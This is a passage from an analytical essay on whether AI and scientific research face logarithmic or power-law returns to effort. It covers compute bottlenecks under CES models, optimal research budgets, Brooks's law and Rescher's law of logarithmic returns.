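Researchers can also produce better ideas rather than more of them. If the quality of ideas has an exponential tail, a laboratory that tests 100 candidates per round expects the best to be 5.2 times as good as the average candidate. If its researchers can discard the worst nine-tenths of ideas before testing, those 100 tests are equivalent to testing 1,000 unfiltered candidates, and the best is expected to be 7.5 times as good as the original average. If the researchers' ideas are instead twice as good on average, the figure is 10.4. The original staff would have to test about 18,000 candidates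 per round to match that.

The logarithm is therefore a poor guide to what smarter researchers could do, even where it correctly describes the return to more researchers. *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, studies AI that improves discovery in this way, by predicting which combinations of existing knowledge have the most potential.

The same process could yield a power law for the rate of progress only if very large percentage gains were much more common than an exponential tail allows. An exponential tail for percentage gains (strictly, for the logarithms of the improvement factors) is equivalent to a Pareto tail for the factors themselves, which already allows for some very large improvements. A power law requires a still fatter tail, which Jones calls log-Pareto. He considers it unrealistic for the economy, partly because it implies far more inequality between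 firm sizes than economists observe. That evidence concerns whole economies, not AI software, but if laboratories advance in rounds of best-of-n search, it favours a logarithmic curve over a power law.

In this example, each new system offers the same distribution of percentage gains as the last. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, considers a case where this does not hold. He wanted to explain why patenting had stayed roughly constant over forty years while research employment rose sharply, and why productivity growth had neither risen with research employment nor fallen. In his model, researchers draw production techniques from a distribution, and a new technique counts only if it beats the best one found so far. Breakthroughs become harder to find as the best technique improves, so producing the same number of patents takes ever more researchers.

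If the tail is Pareto, each breakthrough is on average the same percentage improvement. Productivity growth is proportional to the growth rate of the total stock of research, so it stays constant if research effort grows at a steady rate. If productivity itself has an exponential tail, the same growth in research would add only a constant amount to productivity each year, and percentage growth would fall towards zero. The number of draws in this model includes every past attempt, so its logarithm describes the level a technology has reached, whereas Davidson's logarithm describes the rate of progress.

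Jones doubted that growth depends on a Pareto tail and instead modeled ideas as combinations of ingredients. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes. With an exponential tail, the productivity of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes, and so in proportion to N. Productivity therefore grows at a steady percentage rate if the number of ingredients that researchers have explored does too.

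This removes the logarithm only if researchers can evaluate enormous numbers of recipes. Going from 20 ingredients to 21 adds about a million recipes, and in the model, researchers learn the productivity of all of them when they add the ingredient. If every recipe needs its own experiment, each further ingredient takes twice as much effort as the last, and the logarithm returns. AI systems that could predict the results of most combinations without testing them would bring research closer to the model.

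Jones points out that his model requires a growing flow of valuable new ideas, while Kortum's requires only a constant one. As evidence for combinations, he cites substantial rises in the annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications. Kortum found little trend in American patents, but he counted only domestic ones and wrote in the early 1990s. Patent numbers also depend on how readily companies patent what they find. The rising numbers give Jones's model some support, but they can't show that evaluating combinations takes little effort.

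### A fixed supply of compute or experiments

The remaining mechanism is the compute shortage that began the 2025 exchange. With equal weights on compute and labour, and with both inputs set to 1 today, the CES function with compute fixed becomes

$$Y = \left[0.5 + 0.5\,L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the rate approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ). This ceiling is 5.7 times today's rate at ρ = −0.4 and 32 times at ρ = −0.2.

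| Labour, relative to today | Rate of progress at ρ = −0.4 | At ρ = −0.2 | At ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

The ceiling exists only because compute is fixed. If labour and compute both grow tenfold, the rate of progress grows tenfold at any ρ, so a company that keeps buying hardware raises the ceiling. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At ρ = −0.4, it is 3.6 if the weight is 0.6 and 9.9 if the weight is 0.4.

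As the first row of the table shows, a modest change in labour reveals little about ρ. Forethought notes that economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Over that range, the three columns differ by little more than 2%, which measurement error could easily hide. At a million times today's labour, they differ by a factor of nearly 200. Prices provide more information, because ρ also determines how far companies switch between inputs when one becomes cheaper. But price data from manufacturing can't establish that ρ would stay the same if labour grew a millionfold. Davidson adds that economists chose the CES form more for its convenient theoretical properties than for its fit to evidence.

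His own preferred range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, does not come from data on inputs either. He asked how much faster AI software could improve with unlimited superintelligent researchers and today's compute. He judged a maximum speed-up below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible, and calculated the range from those judgments. He based them on conversations with AI researchers about how abundant labour could help, such as by running smaller experiments, designing them better, stopping them early and optimising every stage of the work. He argued that a washing-machine factory has far less room for such improvements, so estimates from manufacturing should overstate the bottleneck in AI.

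The improvements he listed get more experiments, or more informative ones, out of the same compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Researchers need compute mainly to run experiments, so an input that the CES model holds fixed would grow. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns, however, that progress elsewhere in software may not much reduce the compute that experiments need. It also observes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, which suggests that each depends on the other, though both could also have improved quickly for separate reasons.

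A sceptic can reply that experiments on small or outdated models teach researchers little about the best ones. The version of the CES model with near-frontier experiments expresses this view. If a company's total compute over some period is C_t and its largest training run uses C_f, the number of experiments it could run at 1% of the size of that run is

$$E = 100 \times \frac{C_t}{C_f}$$

A company with enough compute for 20 of its largest training runs could run 2,000 such experiments. If its largest run doubled while its total compute stayed the same, it could run only 1,000. Better algorithms don't raise this number, because the formula depends on compute and not capability. During a software intelligence explosion, E would stay roughly constant as long as the largest run took up the same share of the hardware. The ceilings in the table would then apply again, with experiments in place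 of compute.

Forethought objects that if near-frontier experiments were a tight bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade as the number of such experiments fell, and it sees no sign of a slowdown. One commenter replied that the number need not have fallen within an individual company, because a company can devote half of its training compute to 500 experiments at 0.1% of full size whether its models cost $1 million or $100 million to train. Davidson disagreed, though not confidently.

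The 1% in the definition is also open to question. If researchers could learn as much from experiments at 0.1% of full size, they could run ten times as many, and at ρ = −0.4 the ceiling would rise from 5.7 to 57 times today's rate. Stopping experiments early helps less, since a company that abandons half of them after a tenth of their planned length can run only about 1.8 times as many. Davidson conceded that researchers may learn nothing about frontier models from experiments below a certain size, and that there may be a limit to how well experiments can be designed.

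A single improvement raises the ceiling once, but if additional labour keeps making experiments more efficient, the ceiling keeps rising and the curve changes type. For example, if the number of useful experiments possible with the same compute grows as labour to the power 0.1, a thousand times the labour yields only twice as many experiments. At ρ = −0.4, a millionfold increase in labour then gives 22 times today's rate of progress, instead of 5.6 times without these gains. At very high levels of labour, the curve approaches a power law with an exponent of 0.1, which is low but leaves no ceiling for as long as the efficiency gains continue. Whether fixed compute limits progress therefore depends largely on how far researchers can keep shrinking and improving their experiments.

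Economic estimates of ρ describe what happens when employers hire more workers, but don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. If a smarter researcher is simply equivalent to several ordinary ones, the ceiling is the same for both, and even unlimited superintelligence would speed up progress only 5.7-fold at ρ = −0.4. But a researcher who learns twice as much from each experiment effectively doubles the number of experiments, which doubles the ceiling. AI researchers might both do the work of more people and learn more from each experiment.

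Davidson also expected the inputs to replace each other more easily over time. Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, and he cites an explanation from Charles Jones. If a factory suddenly doubles its workforce without adding equipment, the workers get in one another's way. Over time, its managers find production methods that suit the larger workforce. In Jones's model, the long-run value of ρ is zero.

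People take years or decades to complete such a reorganisation. Davidson suggested that fast-thinking AI systems might do it in days or weeks. This is plausible for planning and rewriting software, but less so for discovering which new research methods work, since that may require experiments, which fixed compute would also limit.

He also mentioned an extreme example in which unlimited AI researchers do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so that labour replaces compute entirely. He did not think it practical. AI researchers run on computers, and would use far more compute to imitate an experiment than the experiment needs, so the example doesn't show how to overcome the limit set by a fixed supply of hardware.

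He also argues that AI can advance by several routes, and that the CES function describes only one of them at a time. Besides running large experiments, companies can extrapolate from small ones, improve the software around a finished model, or use a model's output to produce better training data. A route that depends less on compute than the others becomes more important as labour grows. Suppose that nine-tenths of today's progress comes from a route with ρ = −0.4 and one-tenth from a route with ρ = 0, and that labour on both grows ten-thousandfold while compute stays fixed. The first route speeds up 5.3-fold and the second a hundredfold, so total progress is about 15 times as fast as today, and two-thirds of it comes from the second route. An average ρ from today's research would not reflect this change. However, this result requires the second route to keep yielding improvements at that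 scale without the large experiments that the first one supplied.

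## When diminishing returns make more spending not worth its cost

Whether the logarithm leaves no point in scaling up research beyond a certain level, as Davidson argued, depends on what "no point" means.

Strictly, further research is pointless if extra effort produces no extra progress. This never happens under the logarithmic formula, because its marginal return, 1/(c + x), never reaches zero. A funder who calls further research pointless more likely means that the extra progress is worth less than it costs. If the price of effort and the value of progress are fixed, this becomes true under the logarithm once effort is high enough. People also call further research pointless when a 1% increase in effort raises the rate of progress by a smaller and smaller percentage. This happens under the logarithm too, but a shrinking percentage is not enough to tell whether the money is well spent.

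Suppose a field spends $1 billion a year on research, its research effort is 1,000 times its scale constant, and its progress is worth $100 billion a year. Another 1% of effort would cost $10 million a year and raise the rate of progress by only 0.14%, but that increase would be worth about $140 million a year. In another field, progress might be proportional to effort, with no diminishing returns, but research would still waste money if every $10 million spent brought $5 million in benefits.

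### The best budget under the logarithm

Let V be the value of one unit of the rate of progress, kept up for a year, and let p be the yearly cost of one unit of effort. (The formula's rate equals one unit when effort is about 1.7c.) A funder who wants the largest surplus of value over cost chooses the effort x that maximises

$$V \log\left(1 + \frac{x}{c}\right) - p\,x$$

Another unit of effort is worth buying as long as the progress it adds, V/(c + x), is worth more than p. The two are equal at the best level of effort:

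$$x^{*} = \frac{V}{p} - c$$

The best budget is this effort times its price, or V − pc.

For example, suppose c is 1,000 units of effort, p is $1 million and V is $5 billion. The best level of effort is then 4,000 units, which cost $4 billion and produce progress worth about $8 billion. Doubling effort to 8,000 units would raise the rate of progress by 37%. The additional progress would be worth $2.9 billion but cost $4 billion, so the funder would lose money on the expansion.

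If V is only $0.8 billion, V/p is 800, which is less than c. The first unit of effort then brings progress worth $0.8 million but costs $1 million, and every later unit brings less, so no research is worth funding. When V/p is only slightly above c, a small change in V greatly changes the best level of effort. At a V of $1.1 billion, that level is 100 units, and a 10% rise in V more than doubles it.

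If V is fixed, the best budget is finite, and spending should stop growing once it reaches that level. If V grows, the best budget grows at least in proportion. For example, doubling V from $5 billion to $10 billion raises the best budget from $4 billion to $9 billion. If V grew by 20% every year, a budget well above c should also grow by about 20% a year, and the rate of progress would rise by the same small amount each year. Exponentially growing budgets are therefore compatible with logarithmic returns.

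The elasticity does matter for spending, but it determines a share and not a stopping point. At the best level of effort, another 1% of effort costs 1% of the budget and brings progress of equal value. For any smooth curve, this means that

$$\text{best budget} = \text{elasticity} \times \text{total value of progress}$$

In the example, the elasticity at 4,000 units is about 0.5, and the funder spends $4 billion for progress worth $8 billion. If V were high enough to justify an effort of 1,000c, the elasticity would be 0.14 and the funder should spend 14% of the value of progress on research, which is a smaller share than in the example but of a much larger total.

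### Power laws and ceilings

A power law also has a finite best effort for a fixed V. If the rate of progress is k√x, where k is a constant that sets the units, the best effort is

$$x^{*} = \left(\frac{kV}{2p}\right)^{2}$$

When the exponent λ is 0.5, doubling V quadruples the best level of effort. In general, the best effort grows as V to the power 1/(1 − λ), so doubling V multiplies effort by about 3.2 at λ = 0.4 and by 16 at λ = 0.75. Under a power law with λ below 1, unlike under the logarithm, some research is always worth its cost, because the marginal return is extremely high when effort is close to zero.

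The CES function with ρ = −0.4 and fixed compute has a ceiling of 5.7 times today's rate, but this ceiling doesn't set a definite point at which to stop hiring. When labour L is far above today's level, the marginal return to labour is approximately 5.7 × L^(−1.4). If a funder values progress at V and hires until the value of this return equals the price of labour, the best amount of labour eventually grows as V to the power 1/1.4, or about 0.71. A funder who values progress enough should therefore keep paying for more labour even when the gains in speed are tiny.

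The table compares the three curves, assuming that today's effort is the best choice at today's value of progress and that prices don't change. For the logarithm, today's effort is 4c, as in the example. All figures are multiples of today's.

| Value of progress | Best effort, logarithm | Resulting rate | Best effort, power law with λ = 0.5 | Resulting rate | Best labour, CES with ρ = −0.4 | Resulting rate |
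|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.4 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 12 | 2.4 | 100 | 10 | 14 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,250 | 5.3 | 1 million | 1,000 | 660 | 4.7 |
| 1 million | 1.25 million | 9.6 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 107,000 | 5.5 |

In every column, more research is worth doing as its value rises, so we can't tell from growing budgets alone which curve a field is on. The curves differ in how fast budgets should grow and how much progress funders get for the money. Between the last two rows of the CES column, the amount of labour worth funding rises about 160-fold, while the rate of progress rises by 17%.

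Some other ceilings limit spending more. Under Amdahl's law, the best amount of effort eventually grows as the square root of V. In the earlier example of 100 equally easy ideas that researchers find at random, it grows only as the logarithm of V, so each doubling of an idea's value justifies 69 more units of effort. But on all of these curves, a large enough increase in value would justify exceeding any given level of effort.

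### Brooks's law and fixed stopping points

Spending has a fixed stopping point only if the curve goes completely flat or turns down. The best-known example of a downturn comes from software engineering. Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM computers, in the mid-1960s. Brooks (1975) recalls in *The Mythical Man-Month* that it was late and cost several times the estimate. He later described what happens when managers add people to different kinds of task.

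Some tasks, such as picking cotton, can be split among workers who don't need to talk to one another, so ten times as many workers finish in a tenth of the time. Other tasks consist of steps in a fixed order, so adding workers doesn't speed them up. Where the parts of a task depend on one another, Brooks argued, workers must also spend time on training and coordination. With n workers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four workers have six times as many pairs to coordinate as two. This extra work can eventually outweigh the benefit of dividing the task. Brooks summarized the result as Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though he said he was "oversimplifying outrageously".

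His own example shows how much has to go wrong. Three programmers have four months for a task estimated at twelve person-months, but they take two months to finish the first quarter. If only that quarter was misjudged, nine person-months remain and the three would finish a month late. The manager adds two people, and one of the three spends a month training them. At the end of the third month, seven person-months of the original work remain for five people.

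Brooks concludes that the product will be just as late as if nobody had joined. Training alone would not make it that late, since five people could finish seven person-months of work in 1.4 months, more than two weeks sooner than the original three people could. For his conclusion to hold, dividing the task again and testing for longer must add another three person-months of work. Brooks expected both to add work but did not say how much.

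A simple formula for the downturn follows from the entry *Brooks's Law* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, which has the benefits of dividing work growing with the number of programmers N and the costs of coordination with N². If every pair of colleagues uses up 1% of one person's working time, the useful output of N people is

$$N - 0.01 \times \frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

Output peaks at about 50 units with 100 people, and 200 people produce no more than one person working alone. If a unit of output is worth twice the cost of employing one person, the best team has about 50 members. If it is worth ten times that cost, the best team has about 90. In this case, no value of output, however high, would justify a team of more than about 100.

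But this limit applies to a single project organised in one way. If the same hundred people form ten teams of ten that can work independently, they produce about 95 units instead of 50, and the project can add more teams. A funder can also start a second project for researchers the first can't use. A whole field's progress would fall as effort rises only if its funders kept crowding people into the same projects.

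The limit can also be on how fast a project expands rather than how large it becomes. Brooks cites V. S. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who estimated that a large project can sustain staff growth of 30% a year and that faster growth strains its informal structure. At 30% a year, a project could still grow nearly 14-fold in ten years. A gradual increase in funding may therefore avoid some of the waste that follows a sudden increase of the same size.

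Data on software teams give clearer evidence of diminishing returns than of a fall in total output. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, analysed 201 open-source projects with between 2 and 1,711 contributors. After controlling for how team members edited one another's code, they estimated that doubling a team reduces output per member by 22% to 30%. Total output still rises by 40% to 56%, an elasticity of about 0.5 to 0.6. They measured the amount of code changed, not its value, and other studies using similar data have found that output per member rises with team size. Their estimate also covers projects in general, not just the late ones that Brooks's law concerns.

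In some small experiments, adding more AI systems to a team has reduced its performance. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight copies of a language model discuss a question in turn. In one test on abstract algebra, accuracy rose from 61% with two copies to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. They used 17 questions per subject and ran each test three times, so the fall amounts to about four answers out of 51. Their models were also already old, and the copies commented on a single question rather than dividing up a research programme.

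Coordination among agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) can also seem to limit the returns to spending. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that beyond three or four agents, communication takes up too much of the computation. But that result assumes a fixed computing budget, so each new agent leaves less for the others. It therefore bears on how to divide a given amount of computation, not on whether to buy more. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts Amdahl's law to teams of agents by adding a term for coordination losses. In this model, adding agents always increases the speed-up, but beyond a certain number the gain no longer justifies the cost.

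### Changes in price and value

So far, p and V have been fixed numbers for a single year. In practice the price of effort can fall, and V depends on how long benefits last, who receives them and what competitors do.

If the price of effort falls tenfold in the logarithmic example, the best effort rises from 4,000 units to 49,000, but the best budget rises only from $4 billion to $4.9 billion. Further price cuts could not raise the best budget above $5 billion, the value of V. Under the power law with λ = 0.5, the same tenfold fall in price multiplies the best budget by ten, to $40 billion. Near the CES ceiling, the same fall roughly halves the best budget, because the funder can buy nearly all the available progress for less.

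Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that when efficiency gains made training AI models cheaper, companies spent more on training, not less, because more intelligent systems are so valuable. If the value of progress were constant, companies near the point where more spending is not worth its cost would not behave this way. But that value was probably rising at the same time, and his claim concerns the cost of training models, which is only one part of research effort.

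The value of progress may also rise faster than progress itself. In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) held that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He still saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon, because he thought the social and economic value of intelligence grows "super-exponentially" as intelligence increases linearly. The logic is sound, since if value grows exponentially with intelligence, it grows as a power of the resources. When the exponent of that power is above 1, every further dollar brings more value than the last and no finite budget is best. The premise about value is much less secure, because Altman offered no measurement of it and OpenAI, which he runs, needs investors to believe it.

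Progress also continues to bring benefits after the year in which it is funded. A funder who discounts future benefits by 5% a year should value a permanent improvement at about twenty times its yearly benefit. If the improvement also loses 15% of its value each year as rivals overtake it, the multiple falls to about five. If the $5 billion in the example counts only one year's benefit, the best level of effort rises from 4,000 units to 99,000 for permanent improvements, or to 24,000 for those that lose value.

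Compounding can have an even larger effect. Suppose a technology's growth rate is 0.2 × log(1 + x/c) a year, where x is research effort, and its value is proportional to its level. After ten years, the technology is 4 times as good as at the start if effort is c, and 16 times as good if effort is 3c. Tripling the cost of the programme multiplies the improvement by five, from 3 to 15, so the whole programme has increasing returns even though the growth rate has logarithmic returns.

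Fishing out can reverse this. With β = 1 in the Jones law, the technology ends the decade at 2.4 times its starting level with an effort of c and at 3.8 times with 3c, so tripling the cost only doubles the gain over the starting level. A forecaster therefore needs to know β as well as the logarithm to decide whether a long programme is worth expanding.

Some benefits of research go to people who did not pay for it. A company that receives only half of the $5 billion would choose an effort of 1,500 units, although 4,000 would be best for society. If it receives a fifth, it would do no research. Altman expects AI to resemble the transistor, whose gains spread widely through the economy. Companies may therefore stop expanding research when more would still be worthwhile for society, which is why economists try to measure social returns separately from private ones. Social returns can also be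 lower than private ones, since progress may harm people outside the company, and including that harm lowers V.

Competition gives companies a reason to spend more on research than its direct benefits justify. Suppose two identical companies each earn $1 billion per unit of their own rate of progress, and the faster one also takes $4 billion from the other for each unit of difference between their rates. Neither would do research at the prices in the example if there were no rivalry, but the rivalry leads each to act as if V were $5 billion and spend $4 billion. Because they progress equally fast, neither takes money from the other, and each earns only $1.6 billion from its research. But if one of them stopped, it would lose $6.4 billion to its rival.

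Governments can have similar incentives. Amodei argued that if AI systems help build better ones, a country could turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage. Heavy spending in such a race shows how much the competitors value being ahead, but it is little evidence of whether the spending is worth its cost to society.

### How far Davidson's objection holds

Davidson was right that the logarithm implies a stopping point if value and price stay fixed. The power laws that he and others use for AI research also imply one, and in both cases it moves when value or price changes. So the fact that no science has stopped expanding is not enough to rule out the logarithm.

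His objection is much stronger as a comparison of growth rates. Under the logarithm, the best level of effort, plus c, equals V/p. For a field already well above c, a hundredfold expansion therefore makes sense only if the value of progress has grown about a hundredfold relative to the price of effort. Under a power law, the same expansion requires only a tenfold increase in relative value at λ = 0.5, and about a threefold one at λ = 0.75.

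For research as a whole, suppose that V grows in proportion to total income, because a 1% improvement is worth more in a larger economy. Suppose also that the price of effort, which is largely researchers' pay, grows in proportion to income per person. V/p then grows only as fast as the population. If research is well above its scale constant, the logarithm implies that funders should keep research effort per person roughly constant. If they raised it for generations and the additional research was still worth its cost, the logarithm would be hard to defend.

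A defender of the logarithm can still explain the growth in research effort in several ways. The value of progress may have grown faster than the economy, perhaps because research became useful to more industries. Private companies ignore benefits to others, so funders may have started far below the best level of effort and spent decades catching up. Better coordination may have raised the scale constant, c. In the version of the formula that multiplies the logarithm by c, the best effort is c(V/p − 1), so it can grow even if value and price stay the same. Some of the expansion may also have been wasteful, through rivalry or misjudgement.

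Each of these is plausible for a particular field. It is less plausible that one or another of them makes the growth of every growing science consistent with logarithmic returns. This is the best version of Davidson's argument, and it depends on how much faster research effort has grown than the value of progress relative to its price, and on whether the extra research was worth the money.

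## A logarithm of accumulated effort is a different claim from a logarithm of current effort

Before Davidson objected that the logarithmic formula would not fit other sciences, two authors had proposed logarithmic returns for those sciences. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" in his book *Scientific Progress* (1978). Cotton-Barratt reached the same law from different premises in *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), while studying how funders should choose between research fields.

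The two positions are compatible because they use logarithms of different quantities. Rescher and Cotton-Barratt relate a field's total discoveries to its accumulated effort, meaning all the effort ever put into it. Davidson's formula relates this week's progress to this week's effort. Even if the first relationship holds, a field can still progress ten times faster when its budget rises tenfold.

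### Rescher's inference from steady discoveries

As Cotton-Barratt recounts, Rescher reasoned backwards from the observations that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources science uses grow exponentially. Suppose a field makes ten first-rate discoveries every decade and its accumulated resources double every decade. Each doubling then brings ten discoveries, so the total rises with the logarithm of accumulated resources.

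Rescher's forecast shows that he meant accumulated resources. He expected that if research budgets stopped growing, discoveries would continue at an ever slower pace, which he called logarithmic retardation. If total discoveries depended on the logarithm of each year's budget, a constant budget would bring no new discoveries.

Rescher (1996) explained the pattern by the cost of instruments. In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, he compares research to exploring a space of temperatures, pressures and particle energies, starting from the conditions in which people live. Scientists use up the major findings within reach of one generation of instruments and then need the next, which typically performs about ten times better. He saw no reason to think that more phenomena occur near ordinary conditions than far from them. If each generation allows ten major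 findings and costs ten times as much as the one before, the first ten findings cost 1 unit, the next ten cost 10 and the ten after that cost 100.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt started from a single problem whose difficulty nobody knows even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor. In Cotton-Barratt's model, a problem has a threshold of total resources at which it is solved, and nothing short of the threshold helps. If every order of magnitude between a lower bound a and an upper bound b is equally likely to contain the threshold, the chance of success by the time researchers have spent z is

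$$\frac{\log(z/a)}{\log(b/a)}$$

With bounds of $1 million and $1 billion, the chance of success is one in three by $10 million and two in three by $100 million. Every doubling of total spending between those bounds adds the same amount to that chance. The model fails if part of the difficulty is known. For example, a project that needs $100 million of routine construction in addition to an unknown amount of research has no chance of success at $10 million.

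For a single problem, the logarithm describes what a funder can expect, because the result is all or nothing. Cotton-Barratt extended it to the actual results of a whole field by assuming that the field has many separate problems, that their difficulties spread over several orders of magnitude, that their benefits are unrelated to difficulty, and that no single discovery dwarfs the others. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, they find about as many problems in each order of magnitude of difficulty as in the one before, but solving them takes about ten times as much effort.

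The order in which researchers tackle problems matters less than one might expect. Cotton-Barratt considered researchers who know nothing about difficulty and work on all problems equally. In an example with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, the marginal return fell to about a quarter of its earlier value as total resources rose from 200 to 1,000. With an exact logarithm, it would have fallen to a fifth. The approximation is worse early in a field, when returns may be higher, and near the end, when few problems remain.

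The field in this model resembles the earlier example, where ideas came in equally large groups of increasing difficulty and a year's yield rose with the logarithm of that year's effort. If new easy ideas replace the used ones every year, the logarithm applies to current effort and the field never gets harder. The logarithm applies to accumulated effort if the used ideas are not replaced.

### Evidence for the law

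Cotton-Barratt notes that American drug approvals have risen roughly linearly with time despite exponentially growing resources, though he allows that running out of easy drugs may not fully explain this. He also cites experience curves, the tendency of a product's cost to fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of production. These fit the law if the effort put into learning is proportional to production and if separate improvements multiply. Both examples are consistent with the law, but neither is a test of it against an alternative.

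Gros (2012), in *Pushing the complexity barrier*, drew the same inference from life expectancy. The highest female life expectancy of any country rose by about 2.4 years per decade for some 170 years, while health spending grew roughly exponentially. But the spending data go back only about half a century, and most health spending pays for care rather than research.

Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, made a more direct test with data on 19th-century mathematics and physics. He measured investment by the number of people who contributed to a discipline, and returns by the number of first-rate contributors. A logarithm fitted both disciplines except in their early phases, where a square root seemed to fit better. If the number of contributors grows from 100 to 10,000, the number of first-rate contributors grows tenfold under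 a square root but only doubles under a logarithm.

Even in the mature phases, the law held only as a long-run average. It implies a constant ratio between the growth of returns and the growth of the logarithm of manpower, but Wagner-Döbler found that the ratio fluctuated strongly, and took this as a sign that science advances in cycles. The result also depends on counting only the best work, because new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics showed constant or increasing returns. Cotton-Barratt questions how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress, and historians may remember only a limited number of names from any period.

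Mathematics and physics behaved alike in these data. Rescher's explanation does not easily account for this, because 19th-century mathematicians did not need increasingly expensive instruments. Cotton-Barratt's explanation, that easy problems run out, applies to both disciplines.

### What a tenfold budget does

Let R be accumulated effort and x current effort, the amount that a field adds to R each year. If knowledge K, the field's total discoveries in suitable units, equals log R, its rate of growth is

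$$\frac{dK}{dt} = \frac{x}{R}$$

At any given R, this rate is proportional to current effort. A large budget raises R, so the same effort produces less progress later, but the logarithm doesn't reduce the return on that budget in the year researchers spend it.

Suppose accumulated effort R is 100 and the field spends 5 a year. Accumulated effort is also about 20 times current effort in a field whose effort has long grown by 5% a year. Funders then raise spending to 50 a year and keep it there. For comparison, the table applies Davidson's formula to the same budgets, with the scale constant c set to 5, the level of effort before the increase. All rates are multiples of the rate just before the increase.

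| Years after the increase | Logarithm of accumulated effort, spending 50 | The same, if spending had stayed at 5 | Davidson's formula, spending 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.95 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 0.80 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.67 | 3.5 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.53 | 3.5 |

Under the logarithm of accumulated effort, the field at first progresses ten times faster, but the gain fades as R grows. After 18 years, R is 1,000, ten times its starting value, and the rate of progress has fallen back to what it was before the budget increase. Under Davidson's formula, the same budget raises the rate only 3.5-fold, but the rate stays at that level as long as the spending does, because the formula doesn't make progress harder as research accumulates.

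Davidson's formula is therefore more pessimistic only at first. After just under four years, it gives the higher rate of progress. After a decade, the two formulas give about the same total progress since the increase, roughly 35 years' worth at the old rate, and beyond that Davidson's gives more.

The difference is greater for the expansions that forecasters of automated research consider. If effort in this field jumped a thousandfold, to 5,000 a year, the logarithm of accumulated effort would give about 79 years' worth of progress in the first year, while Davidson's formula would give 10 years' worth.

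### The same logarithm inside the Jones law

The Jones law contains Rescher's logarithm as a special case. With no stepping on toes (λ = 1), it reads

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \theta\,x\,A^{-\beta}$$

Multiplying both sides by A to the power β gives

$$A^{\beta-1}\dot{A} = \theta\,x$$

The left side is the rate of change of A^β/β, and x is the rate of change of R. Adding up both sides over time gives

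$$A^{\beta} = \beta\,\theta\,R$$

provided that R includes enough effort at the start to account for the technology's initial level. Technology to the power β is then proportional to accumulated effort, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log A = \frac{1}{\beta}\log R + \text{constant}$$

The growth rate of technology is x/(βR), which is the x/R of the previous example multiplied by a constant. So the logarithm of accumulated effort represents only fishing out, while Davidson's logarithm of current effort represents only stepping on toes.

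The integrated law also shows why one field can appear to have different kinds of returns, depending on how progress is measured. If β is 0.5, the technology's level rises with the square of accumulated effort, but the number of times it has doubled rises only with the logarithm of that effort. The number of transistors on a chip has grown faster than the research spending behind it, so returns appear to be increasing if progress is measured in transistors instead of doublings.

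Davidson uses a logarithm of accumulated effort when he estimates how hard software improvements are to find. He asks how many times software doubles when cumulative research inputs double. If that number is the same for every doubling of inputs, the logarithm of the software level rises linearly with the logarithm of accumulated inputs. When λ = 1, the number is 1/β. His objection to logarithmic returns in the forum exchange can therefore apply only to a logarithm that reduces the effect of current effort.

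When effort grows at a steady percentage rate, the Jones law produces a straight line for any λ, with a slope of λ/β instead of 1/β. We therefore can't use a record of smooth growth to distinguish stepping on toes from fishing out.

Smooth growth in effort can still be evidence against Davidson's formula taken alone. If effort starts at c and grows by 5% a year, it rises tenfold in 47 years, and under the formula the rate of progress rises 3.5-fold over that time. Rescher observed that the pace stayed about the same. The formula can fit such a record only if fishing out cancels the rise.

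### Surges, steady growth and stopping points

If knowledge depends only on accumulated effort, the pace of spending doesn't change how much progress a given amount of effort brings. In the example, 500 units of effort bring the same 36 years' worth of progress whether the field spends them in one year or over a century, so a funder who wants results soon should spend early. Under Davidson's formula, 500 units bring 100 years' worth of progress at 5 units a year, 35 at 50 units a year, and less than 7 if the field spends them all in one year, so a funder who can wait should spread the money out.

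The two logarithms also imply different outcomes if spending stops growing. Under Davidson's formula, a constant budget keeps the rate of progress constant, and an exponentially growing budget makes the rate rise linearly. Under the logarithm of accumulated effort, progress slows on a constant budget, and a steady rate requires exponential growth. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) treats constant progress from exponentially growing inputs as the "null hypothesis", the result to expect in a field unless there is a reason to expect another. On this view, rising research budgets are not evidence that a field has avoided logarithmic returns.

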